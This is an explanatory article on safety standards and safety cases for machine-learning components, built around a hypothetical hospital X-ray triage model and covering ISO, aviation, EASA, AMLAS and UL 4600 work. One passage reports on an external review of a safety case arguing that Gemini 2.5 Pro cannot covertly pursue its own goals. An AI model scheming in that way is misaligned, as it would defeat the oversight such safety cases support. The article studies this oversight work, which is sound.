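The X-ray model is hard to classify because its role in safety depends on how a hospital uses it. At a hospital that used to read scans in order of arrival and has kept the same staff, the model controls the queue, but no one relies on it for protection. If the hospital then cuts its night shift because it expects the model to flag anything urgent, the model becomes part of a safety function, even though neither the company nor the software has changed. The company should therefore state in its instructions for use whether hospitals may reduce staffing because of the model.

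TR 5469 sorts AI technology into classes by how far existing standards can apply to it, and into usage levels by its effect on the system. A simple learned formula that an engineer can read might fit the existing standards. A deep network would need additional methods to cover what engineers cannot check with those standards, and for some networks there may not yet be any known methods that are good enough.

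IEC 61508 ranks three ways to reduce risk: a safer design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. TR 5469 deals only with guards and protective devices, and provides no method for using AI in the other two. At a hospital, the safer design might be having enough radiologists to read every scan within the hour, the protective device might be the 12-hour alarm, and the information might be a warning about the model's miss rate.

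ISO and IEC are replacing the report with a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to the German standards body DIN, and Part 2 will give guidance. BSI, the British standards body, says the international committees for AI and for functional safety are drafting the series jointly. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft still has to go through further voting, so a company that wants to put a neural network inside a safety function currently has no general international standard to conform to.

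### ISO/PAS 8800 and the stop-sign detector

Standards for road vehicles are more developed. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards from performance limits, such as a camera system missing a stop sign in fog even though nothing is broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on both standards to address AI. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that can contain requirements.

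*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, applies the specification to a detector that finds stop signs in a self-driving car's video.

In the example, a safety analysis sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers then derive safety requirements for the detector from the camera's frame rate, the car's speed and its braking distance. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and avoid false detections in more than 99% of frames.

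These numbers can be judged only together with the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate of false detections means one about every three seconds, and the car's decision software has to ignore those that do not persist. At 50 km/h, the car gets about 170 frames of a sign within 80 metres, so missing 5% of them hardly matters if the misses are scattered. But if the 95% figure is an average over all signs, a detector could meet it while missing one sign in 20 completely, for example every sign partly behind a tree.

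**Requirements for the model.** Engineers then translate the safety requirements into measurable requirements for the model. Hawkins uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes the model draws. The detector must score at least 0.90 across a table of conditions covering rain, fog, glare, daylight, hidden signs and damaged signs. Because a model with few false detections can miss more signs and still reach 0.90, Hawkins requires a justification that this threshold satisfies all three of the original safety requirements.

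The image data must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads for a car that will drive in Britain. The team removes signs that Britain does not use, trains the people who draw the bounding boxes, merges several rare wildlife signs into one class, and discards surplus speed-limit signs. It creates artificial rain, fog and glare where there are too few real examples.

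Completeness is the hardest of these to achieve. The table of conditions has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of the other factors, which makes 1,728 combinations. The original dataset has 43 types of sign, so even one image of each type in each combination would require more than 74,000 images. Some combinations cannot occur, but many of the rest will have few real images or none.

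In the design stage, the team starts from a network that an autonomous truck used, trains many candidates and chooses the one that best balances missed signs against false detections. It logs each decision and the reason for it.

For verification, separate staff build a dataset with extra images of extreme conditions and of combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as fog with a partly hidden sign. They then add artificial haze until the model fails. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5.

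Hawkins notes that verification may show that the team has to return to earlier phases, for example to agree that the car should not drive in fog above a certain density. That limit would be legitimate, but the car would then need to measure the fog reliably.

The process suits the X-ray model well. The company could replace the table of weather conditions with one of scanner types, portable machines, patients' ages and body positions, and test the model on each urgent finding under each condition. The example ends at verification, so it is less helpful for later stages. ISO/PAS 8800 does cover operation. Among other things, it requires developers to identify safety requirements for operation and to have a data process that responds to weaknesses they find after release.

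### ED-324/ARP6983

In aviation, a joint committee of EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States has been working since 2019 on a standard known as both ED-324 and ARP6983. An August 2025 presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025), describes the seventh draft.

Its central idea is the machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers treat the constituent as a single unit for assurance. In the X-ray system, it would include the weights and the contrast adjustment but not the code that reorders the queue. Existing standards still apply to everything outside the constituent, while developers follow a separate process for the constituent's data, training and verification. They then show that the model performs on the aircraft's smaller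 computers as it did in training.

The draft covers only supervised learning, in which every training example has a correct answer, and only models that stop learning before release. It also excludes any use above level C, or its equivalent for air traffic control. Level C is for software whose failure could cause a "major" problem, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload, but not a crash.

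Aviation guidance for large aircraft expects major failures to occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and catastrophic failures less than once in a billion. By the rule of three, demonstrating those rates through testing alone would take 300,000 and 3 billion hours without a failure. DO-178C relies on tracing and coverage instead of assigning software a failure probability. These methods provide much less evidence that a learned component is safe, so more of that evidence has to come from testing.

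SAE International and EUROCAE treat a released model as ordinary software, which is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. Elsewhere they describe safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and acceptable error. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model meets its required error rate, since a model with a permitted error rate of 1% will still give some wrong answers.

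The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A collection of use cases and a study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, are due in June 2027.

Both regulators take part in the work, and both have reservations. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worried that the standard would come too late to support its own rules. The FAA has a more fundamental objection, which is that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on how the finished model behaves. It wants evidence of properties such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input. The FAA is right that a good process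 can still produce a bad model, but the evaluation it wants depends on test data, which reviewers can judge only if they know how the developers collected it.

The FAA has meanwhile gained experience from a real product. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, replacing a calculation that needed much more computing power. A pilot can ignore the recommendation, so the function is at level D. Collins submitted its network design, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a way for the company to show compliance under existing rules. The case shows that approval is possible for a use that poses very little danger.

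### EASA's rules

In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2), and sets general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A company using unsupervised learning could therefore be subject to the rules but have no agreed industry method for complying, because ED-324 would not cover its system.

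The rules are not final. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA has also issued technical guidance as concept papers. In June, it released a draft of the latest one (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation" (Level 3), in which the human user may not be present. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

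*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA for setting objectives without specifying tools and methods for meeting them. The omission is partly deliberate, because regulators often leave methods to industry standards. But the main industry standard, ED-324, has not been published yet, so until it is, a developer has to agree on methods with the regulator case by case.

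### What each document asks for after release

| Document | Operation after release |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Discusses drift, monitoring and incident feedback, but contains no requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requires developers to identify safety requirements for operation and to update their data process when they find weaknesses in use |
| ED-324/ARP6983, August 2025 draft | Excludes learning in service and treats the released model as ordinary software |
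| EASA's proposal | Forbids learning in service; requires performance indicators, continuous monitoring, traceable records and controlled updates |

EASA outlines its approach in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Under this approach, developers retrain models offline and release them through a documented change process, while monitoring detects any decline in performance. The X-ray company already needs similar approval and monitoring procedures.

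ED-324's approach is weaker on drift, which is much less of a problem for ordinary software. Existing aviation rules on reporting faults would still apply and would catch an obvious failure. A gradual decline is harder to notice because, when the requirement allows some errors, no single wrong answer looks like a fault.

The National Academies go further than any of these documents. They argue that a system in an "open world", where it will meet things nobody anticipated, needs a permanent process for detecting novelties, collecting data on them and retraining. The system doesn't have to learn in service, so this is compatible with EASA's ban. But by this argument, a developer who stops collecting data after approval is no longer maintaining the system's safety.

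### Guard the model or assure it

Engineers can make a system with a learned component safer by adding a simple conventional monitor that intervenes when something goes wrong, or by gathering enough evidence about the component itself to trust it.

A separate guard can reduce the danger from an unreliable learned controller. Suppose the controller sets the temperature of a furnace and orders a dangerous temperature once in 1,000 hours. A cut-off switches the furnace off above a fixed limit, and fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the furnace overheats once in a million hours. Engineers don't have to understand the controller's weights or make it very reliable. They can concentrate on the cut-off, which is small enough to trace and test completely.

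This works because the danger is easy to measure and switching off is safe. Many tasks given to neural networks meet neither condition. To catch a missed stop sign, a monitor would have to recognise stop signs itself, which nobody could program by hand. A map of known signs would help, but not with a temporary sign at roadworks. Switching off can also be unsafe, since an aircraft in flight cannot stop when its monitor raises an alarm.

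A guard can instead check whether conditions are suitable for the model. In Hawkins's example, conventional software rejects images that are too dark or come from a damaged camera, and the car can then move to a safe state. Detecting subtler problems usually requires a second learned component, which makes its own errors. The National Academies recommend giving each learned component a novelty detector, but warn that such detectors are never perfect. A network learns only the features that its training task requires, so it may represent an unfamiliar object the same way as a familiar one. Developers can estimate a detector's error rate using known novelties, but they can't check before release whether these resemble the ones it will encounter in use.

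Directly assuring the learned component avoids these problems and is often the only option for perception. But the evidence is mostly statistical, and the National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their training favours common cases over rare ones. In Halldale's article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes the stricter position that any "black box" whose decisions people cannot follow is unsuitable for safety-critical use. This would rule out most neural networks, however well they performed in tests.

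Regulators have limited how much a guard can reduce a developer's assurance work. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower the assurance level of a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system, and that the FAA did not lower it for Collins either. This is sensible when the rest of the system cannot independently catch the component's errors. It seems too strict for the furnace, where the cut-off does not depend on the controller.

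The choice therefore depends mostly on whether conventional software can measure the danger directly and whether the system has a safe state it can enter. Conventional software can easily measure temperature, distance and waiting time, but it has difficulty detecting a stop sign or a collapsed lung.

### Both approaches in the X-ray example

The 12-hour alarm is a conventional guard against long waits, and the hospital's software could also move each overdue scan to the front of the queue. An engineer can trace this rule to a few lines of code and test it on unusual cases, such as a scan with no arrival time or a night when the clocks change. The rule should run separately from the triage software, because otherwise one crash could disable both.

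The guard would do little in a hospital with a long backlog. In the NHS trial, the median wait for a report was 34 hours even with AI prioritisation, so a 12-hour limit would send more than half of all scans to the front, and the priority queue would work much like an ordinary one. Such a hospital would need a longer limit, more staff or both.

The twelve-hour limit is also too long for some patients. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 urgent scans the model misses each year can safely wait that long, and the other 100 show conditions that need treatment within an hour or two. The guard protects only the 900, so the safety of the other 100 depends on the model. A one-hour limit would protect them only in hospitals that already read nearly every scan within an hour.

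A second model would help these patients less if it made the same mistakes as the first, as models that learn from similar scans and labels tend to do. If each model missed 2% of urgent scans independently, both would miss the same scan only 0.04% of the time, or 20 times a year instead of 1,000. If half of each model's misses were scans that both would always miss, the total would fall only to about 500. Flagging a scan whenever either model does would also delay more of the other patients, because false alarms would rise from 95,000 a year to about 180,000 if the two models' false alarms were independent.

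The company still has to assure the model itself, but it can now limit this work to the most time-critical conditions. Suppose these conditions account for 5,000 of the 50,000 urgent scans a year, which makes the 100 misses a miss rate of 2%. To support a claim that the rate is at most 1%, the company would need 299 of these scans without a miss, and the 200 hospitals would take that many in about three weeks. The company would also need to test portable machines, older scanners and partly hidden findings separately, as Hawkins does with fog and damaged signs.

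If the model fails, the company can keep selling it for conditions that can wait 12 hours and tell hospitals not to rely on it for more urgent ones. A ward doctor who suspects a collapsed lung would then have to phone the radiologist, as before the hospital had the model.

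## Safety cases and how to keep them valid

The X-ray company now has test results, a 12-hour alarm and a warning in its instructions for use. It still needs a safety case, which is a written explanation of how these fit together and why the remaining risk is acceptable. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

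### Claim, argument, evidence and context

- **Claim:** a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model misses at most 3% of urgent scans".
- **Evidence:** a record that bears on the claim, such as a test in which the model missed 20 of 1,000 urgent scans.
- **Argument:** the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. Here, 20 misses in 1,000 give a 95% upper bound of 2.9%, and the scans are a fair sample of those the hospitals take.
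- **Context:** the conditions under which the claim holds, such as one release, certain types of scanner and adult patients.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top, smaller claims support it, and each branch should end in evidence. Assumptions have their own symbol. A reviewer can immediately see if a claim has nothing underneath it.

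Reusing an argument from an earlier safety case saves work, but can be dangerous if the argument does not fit the new system. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends reducing that danger with patterns, templates that keep the structure of a good argument and leave blanks for each system's details.

A test report contains only evidence. It can record the 20 misses, but not why they are tolerable in a hospital that may take four days to read its ordinary queue. A certificate records an outside body's judgement that something meets a standard. Either can serve as evidence in a safety case. Readers have to take a certificate largely on trust, while a safety case sets out each step so that a critic can dispute it.

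### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component. Developers work on the case while they develop the model, and may have to return to earlier stages if they find a problem at a later one.

| Stage | What the team must produce | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, whatever technology it uses | Bring urgent scans forward, on listed scanners, in hospitals with a stated reading routine |
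| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and a check that they match stage 1 | A miss rate of at most 3%, including on portable machines |
| 3. Data | Justified data requirements; separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification; a log of how the team made them; validation results | A rule that two radiologists label each scan, and a record of their disagreements |
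| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The reasons for choosing one of 20 candidates |
| 5. Verification | Results on data the developers have not used, and a justification of those data | Results for each urgent finding and scanner type |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions about the equipment and inputs, a check of the actual platform, and integration test results | Proof that the model works with each hospital's software |

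Each stage also ends with a completed argument pattern, and the six patterns together form the safety case for the component.

The development stages in AMLAS resemble those in the ISO/PAS 8800 stop-sign example. AMLAS is more distinctive in how much detail it requires about the setting where the system will be used. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, cancer screening from X-rays, the requirements depend on how closely an independent clinician checks the output. The team also has to list the permitted imaging devices because performance may vary between them.

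For verification, Paterson and colleagues recommend adding mathematical proof to testing where possible. For example, a proof can show that simulated fog below a certain level will not change the model's answer on any image in the verification set. The proof applies only to those images and that way of simulating fog, and current methods cannot handle many of the large networks used in industry.

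Deployment can invalidate earlier work. For example, if a hospital will run a compressed copy of the X-ray model, the company has to repeat the verification tests on that hospital's computers.

AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before release. Its argument also depends on an explicit assumption that the analysis of the wider system has given the component the right safety requirements. If that assumption is false, a team could complete all six stages and produce a good safety case for the wrong requirements.

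### A small safety case for the X-ray model

Suppose the company corrects the labels in dataset B and trains release 7. The company's main claim is that using release 7 to order the queue is acceptably safe for adult chest X-rays in hospitals that read at least 95% of ordinary-queue scans within 12 hours. Five smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model misses at most 3% of urgent scans | 20 misses among 1,000 urgent test scans |
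| False alarms do not delay other patients too much | Waiting times at 20 hospitals during a canary release |
| A radiologist promptly reads any scan still waiting after 12 hours | Tests of the alarm software and logs of radiologists' responses |
| Every hospital runs the release that the company tested | Hashes from all 200 sites |
| Patients who cannot wait 12 hours do not depend on the model | Instructions telling ward doctors to phone the radiologist |

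The weakest claim is the last one, which concerns the 100 missed scans a year that show conditions needing treatment within an hour or two. The instructions show what the company told doctors to do, but not whether doctors do it. A doctor who has seen the model flag 49 out of 50 of these cases may well stop phoning. If doctors phoned for 90 of the 100 missed cases, the other ten patients each year would have neither a flag from the model nor a phone call.

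Testing the model on another 20,000 scans would strengthen the first claim but not this one. The company could get better evidence by switching triage on or off at random each day, as the NHS trial did, and counting calls from the wards. It should count only calls about scans the model did not flag, or would not have flagged, because radiologists may read flagged scans before anyone needs to phone. Fewer calls on triage days would suggest that doctors had begun to rely on the model.

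AMLAS would be most useful for the claims about the model and its deployment. The claims about radiologists and ward doctors belong in a safety case for the whole hospital system. Hawkins and colleagues tell teams to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, when they set the component's requirements, but teams also need to find out how often doctors phone.

### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

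UL 4600 is a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, chiefly self-driving vehicles, and it centres the evaluation on the safety case. It lists topics the case must address but does not recommend particular technologies or methods, according to *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023). The topics for machine learning include whether the training and test data are acceptable and whether the model copes acceptably with variation in its inputs (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, *Introducing The ML FMEA*). The developer has to justify its definition of "acceptable".

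The standard also uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether claims in the safety case still hold. For example, the safety case assumes that radiologists answer 99% of 12-hour alarms. A safety performance indicator would compare the actual share to that figure, while an ordinary dashboard might show only how many alarms went off last month.

This can expose a false claim before it harms anyone. About 856,000 scans a year go into the ordinary queue. If 5% of them are still unread after 12 hours, there are about 43,000 alarms a year, or 18 a month at an average hospital. When radiologists answer 99% of alarms, a hospital has two or more unanswered alarms in about one month out of 70. If they answered only 80%, it would have two or more in nine months out of ten. The company could discover the problem within a month or two, even though the same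 hospital has only five missed urgent scans a year.

With 200 hospitals, that threshold would still produce about three false warnings a month. A phone call to each hospital would probably be enough to deal with them.

### Building the safety case into the pipeline

A company that releases a new model every quarter has to update its safety case at least as often. Several research groups have tried to use the production pipeline to produce the evidence a safety case needs.

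SMIRK is an open demonstrator for automatic emergency braking. It uses a learned model to recognise pedestrians and an out-of-distribution monitor to reject unfamiliar camera images. Its developers, Borg and colleagues, used AMLAS to write a safety case for the learned component. Paterson and colleagues report that the SMIRK team found the context and the safety requirements especially important, particularly when combined with further simulation tests. The demonstrator and its safety case are public, so outsiders can criticise both, which is rarely possible with a commercial braking system.

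Zeller and colleagues, at Siemens, outlined a broader process for driverless regional trains that must detect obstacles on the track. Railway software traditionally changes only every few months or years, partly because reassessment takes long, but a learned obstacle detector would need more frequent updates. The proposed process runs three sets of activities together: nine stages of system engineering, four of data and model work, and six of safety engineering. Test results from the first two sets go into a safety case written in Goal Structuring Notation.

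Testing of a new version would start with the model alone, then move to the software in simulation, and then to the software on the train's hardware. The new version would next run in shadow mode on a test track, and it would control the train only after passing that stage. Independent assessors would review the safety case before passengers travelled with the new version.

The process is an outline. The Siemens team planned to build it as an automated pipeline and evaluate it in an industrial use case, but some of the hardest parts were still open problems, including how to adapt the safety case automatically when the data or operating conditions change and how assessors could reuse earlier results for a modified system. Those two problems cause much of the delay that the process is meant to remove.

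*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao) proposes the Composable Assurance Framework, which focuses on evidence and gives each safety property a machine-readable record. The record contains the property's name and description, the metric, its value, the test conditions, and evidence that includes the hash of the tested file. Rules calculate how these properties change when developers modify or combine components, and an automatic gate blocks any release that breaks the safety policy.

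Zhao illustrates this with a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 95%, and developers add 2,000 with an accuracy of 80%. The framework calculates a new accuracy of 92%:

(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92

This is correct for the collection but could mislead a developer about the answers. If 60% of users' questions concern the new documents, the documents used for the answers have an average accuracy of only 86%.

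Another suggested rule gives two combined models the lower of their two robustness scores. Whether this is conservative, as Zhao says, depends on how the models work together. Suppose one X-ray model catches 80% of difficult cases, another catches 60%, and the software flags a scan only if both do. The pair could catch as few as 40%, because the 20% that the first model misses might not overlap with the 40% that the second misses.

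In the last part of the walk-through, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5%, probably because users have started asking about topics that the documents cover poorly. The policy's limit for automatic rollback is 4%, so the pipeline restores the previous version. But the previous version would face the same questions, and nothing in the example suggests that it would answer them better. The automation responds quickly when a claim fails, but someone still has to find the cause.

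### Estimating failures by situation

A single failure rate can hide a dangerous weakness, as with the X-ray model that misses 2% of urgent scans overall but 8% on old machines. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a component's operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate estimate for each. With a neutral starting assumption, a component that succeeds in *r* of *n* cases gets:

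estimated success rate = (*r* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*n* + 2)

In a situation with no data, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1, its maximum. More cases reduce the uncertainty. If the system gives an 80% probability of rain, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. CUBICS can combine the estimates for each situation into one overall figure, weighting each by how often the situation occurs.

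Herd and colleagues first simulated eight situations with known failure rates, and after 5,000 trials the estimates were close to the true values. They then tested a pedestrian detector on recorded driving images from a public dataset.

| Situation | People in the images | Detected | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
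| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

Readers can't infer the result in fog from the overall figure. Twenty-two people is a small sample, but the result is already worrying. If the true rate were 65% and the cases were independent, the detector would find five or fewer of the 22 in less than one in 10,000 such samples. The cases may not be independent, since several people could have been in the same image.

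The method has two limits that matter for a safety case. Ten factors with three levels each would make 59,049 situations, more than the number of urgent scans per year in the X-ray example, so most would have little or no data. Sorting cases into the wrong situation also distorts the results most where data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues moved successful clear-day detections into the fog group, the detector soon looked better in fog than it was. A hospital could cause the same error by recording portable X-rays as ordinary ones.

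CUBICS also gives old evidence as much weight as new. If the X-ray company had 10,000 results from before a hospital changed its scanners and 500 from afterwards, the old results would dominate the estimate. To avoid this, the company would have to know that the hospital had bought new scanners and start a new situation for them.

### Failure analysis of the training pipeline

Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, looks for faults in how a team builds a model. Schmitt and colleagues adapt failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method manufacturers have long used to find weak steps in a process. They divide the machine-learning pipeline into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model, and list the possible failures in each, with their causes and remedies.

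The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the scores. At the X-ray company, a script that mislabels scans might score 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which gives 216. A slow data transfer might score 3 × 6 × 2 = 36, so the company should deal with the script first.

Failures of very different severity can also have the same product. Scores of 10 × 2 × 2 and 2 × 4 × 5 both give 40, but the first failure could kill a patient and the second might be a minor nuisance. A team should therefore look at the severity score separately.

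The template is useful as a checklist, although some of its remedies don't match the failures. For example, Schmitt and colleagues suggest automatically tuning the model's settings to address the wrong choice of learning algorithm, but this might only produce the best version of an unsuitable model. They present the analysis as one piece of evidence for a wider safety case and leave demonstrating its benefits to future work.

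### Tests in real operation

In the work described here, none of these five projects reported a test in live operation. SMIRK's tests were in simulation, CUBICS used simulated and recorded data, and Zhao's chatbot was an illustration. The railway process and Torc's analysis had not yet had a full trial.

AMLAS has come closer to everyday use. Paterson and colleagues cite its application to a wildfire alert system and to the "AI Clinician", which recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis patients. The hardest part for the AI Clinician was deciding what counts as unsafe treatment, which required doctors, developers and safety engineers to work together.

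Another application, a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer, is in clinical trials and clinical use. During deployment, the team found hazards it had not identified during design. In one, the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue, an error that a test counting only correct diagnoses would have missed. The team therefore returned to the hazard analysis, on which the first stage of AMLAS depends.

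### What should reopen a safety case

A safety case can become invalid without anyone editing it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers specify in advance what should trigger a reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability, a change in how people use the system or new information about threats. Developers should also state which model version, setting and measurable levels of capability the case covers.

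The case Barrett and colleagues reviewed was an argument that Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. It was meant to remain valid for the model's "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers considered this limit too informal because it was not tied to anything measurable. A successor could gain the missing abilities in one month or still lack them after six.

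They also noted that some of those abilities, such as planning, make a model more useful, so the developer was working to improve them. The X-ray company is in an easier position because making its model more accurate usually strengthens its safety case. When a case depends on what a model cannot do, ordinary progress can invalidate it, so the developer should specify which observed behaviour would mean the case no longer holds.

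For the X-ray model, the list of triggers might look like this:

| Trigger | Example | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| New version | The company retrains the model | Miss rate, false alarms and installation at each site |
| Changed setting | A hospital raises the threshold to reduce false alarms | Miss rate at that hospital |
| Drift | A new scanner produces sharper images | Miss rate on that scanner |
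| Changed working practice | A hospital cuts its night shift | Reading times and responses to the 12-hour alarm |
| New medical knowledge | A guideline reclassifies a finding as urgent | The definition of urgent, and all test results that use it |
| Incident | A ward doctor did not phone because the model had not flagged the scan | The claim that these patients do not depend on the model |

The company should also set an expiry date, perhaps a year, because a trigger works only if someone notices it.

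A company can sometimes reopen a case without withdrawing the model. If one hospital raises its threshold, the company can ask it to restore the old setting while engineers test the new one, and the other 199 hospitals can continue as before. A new guideline affects all 200, and the company may have to tell them not to rely on the model for the reclassified finding until it has new results.

Incidents need the most judgement. The safety case already allows for about 1,000 missed scans a year, so a single missed scan does not contradict the claimed miss rate. An unread scan that did not set off the 12-hour alarm would be much more serious evidence, because the case depends on the alarm always working. If an incident is of an unlisted kind, such as the incomplete marking of cancerous tissue, the team has to reconsider the hazard analysis as well as the claim.

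### Objections to safety cases

A common objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and a company selling the system has a further reason to do so. The X-ray company might audit phone calls only at its most cooperative hospitals, then report in good faith that ward doctors follow the instructions.

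Barrett and colleagues propose countering the bias with external reviewers who actively try to show that the system is unsafe. AMLAS has a smaller safeguard, keeping the verification data and tests independent of the developers. Neither removes the bias, because the company still decides much of what reviewers see. But a written argument at least gives reviewers something specific to challenge, such as the inference that doctors phone because they were told to.

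Safety cases are also expensive, and much of the cost comes after the first version. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found upkeep to be largely manual, costly and prone to error. The same research found that engineers tend to overestimate how much a change affects, so they repeat work unnecessarily.

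Zhao proposes recording which claims depend on which files. When a dataset changes, the pipeline rechecks only the claims that depend on it and keeps the other results. This could save the X-ray company a lot of work after a routine retraining. It would not help when a hospital cuts its night shift, because no file in the pipeline changes and the software would still treat the old results as valid.

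Abeywickrama and colleagues address the manual work with a software tool that rewrites parts of the argument when certain verification results change. They demonstrated it on a hypothetical robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. They also propose monitors that would reopen a claim when the robot's behaviour contradicts an assumption, or when confidence in it falls below a set level. They have built only the design-stage part of the system, and engineers still have to link the results from one of its two verification tools by hand.

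Automatic updating is a good way to keep figures current, but it would also make it easier for a company to issue a new safety case every quarter without anyone rereading the argument. At the X-ray company, the software could update the miss rate, waiting times and hashes after each release and leave the claim about ward doctors unchanged. A person should therefore review that claim at every release, even when none of the files behind it have changed.

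## What compliance shows about safety

A company that meets every law and standard that applies to it will probably want its customers to conclude that its product is safe. The conclusion follows only if four premises are true:

1. The company does what its documents say.
2. The required processes catch the failures that cause harm.
3. They catch those failures in time.
4. The evidence still holds for the version now running.

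Small doubts about each premise add up. If a hospital's safety officer is 90% sure of each of the four premises, and the premises are independent, the officer can be 66% sure that all four are true (0.9 to the power of 4). If they are not independent, the figure could be as low as 60%. If a premise is false, the X-ray model could still be safe, but the hospital would need another reason to believe so.

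### Who checks the company

The first premise is more credible if someone competent has checked it. The four kinds of checker mentioned so far have very different powers.

| Checker | What it examines | Who chooses the checker | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider itself | Its own quality management system and technical documentation | The provider | Correct what it finds |
| Notified body | The same, plus data and extra tests where necessary | The provider | Refuse or withdraw a certificate |
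| ISO/IEC 42001 auditor | The management system, within a stated scope | The company | Refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| Bank examiner | Almost anything at the bank | The government | Criticise the bank and demand changes |

For most Annex III uses under the AI Act, such as hiring software, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration of conformity. Self-assessment is cheap, and the assessors know the product well, but outsiders may never review their work.

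The X-ray company would need a notified body to assess its product. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that a member state has authorised to do this work. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the notified body can also ask for the training data and further tests.

ISO/IEC 42001 auditors work for certification bodies, and a national accreditation body checks that these bodies are competent. A certificate normally lasts three years, with an audit every year. Auditors interview staff and read only a sample of the records, so they can easily miss an occasional lapse. Suppose the X-ray company made 40 changes to its software last year and skipped the clinical lead's review for two of them. An auditor who picks five changes at random has a 76% chance of missing both.

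A more serious worry is that companies choose and pay most of these checkers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution.

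The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, audited its quality system. The auditors announced their visits, and the company hid the evidence before they came. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on signs of a problem. EU medical device rules adopted the same year require a surprise audit at least once every five years.

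Both cases suggest that better rules for auditors can make the first premise more credible. Neither shows that outside checks are useless.

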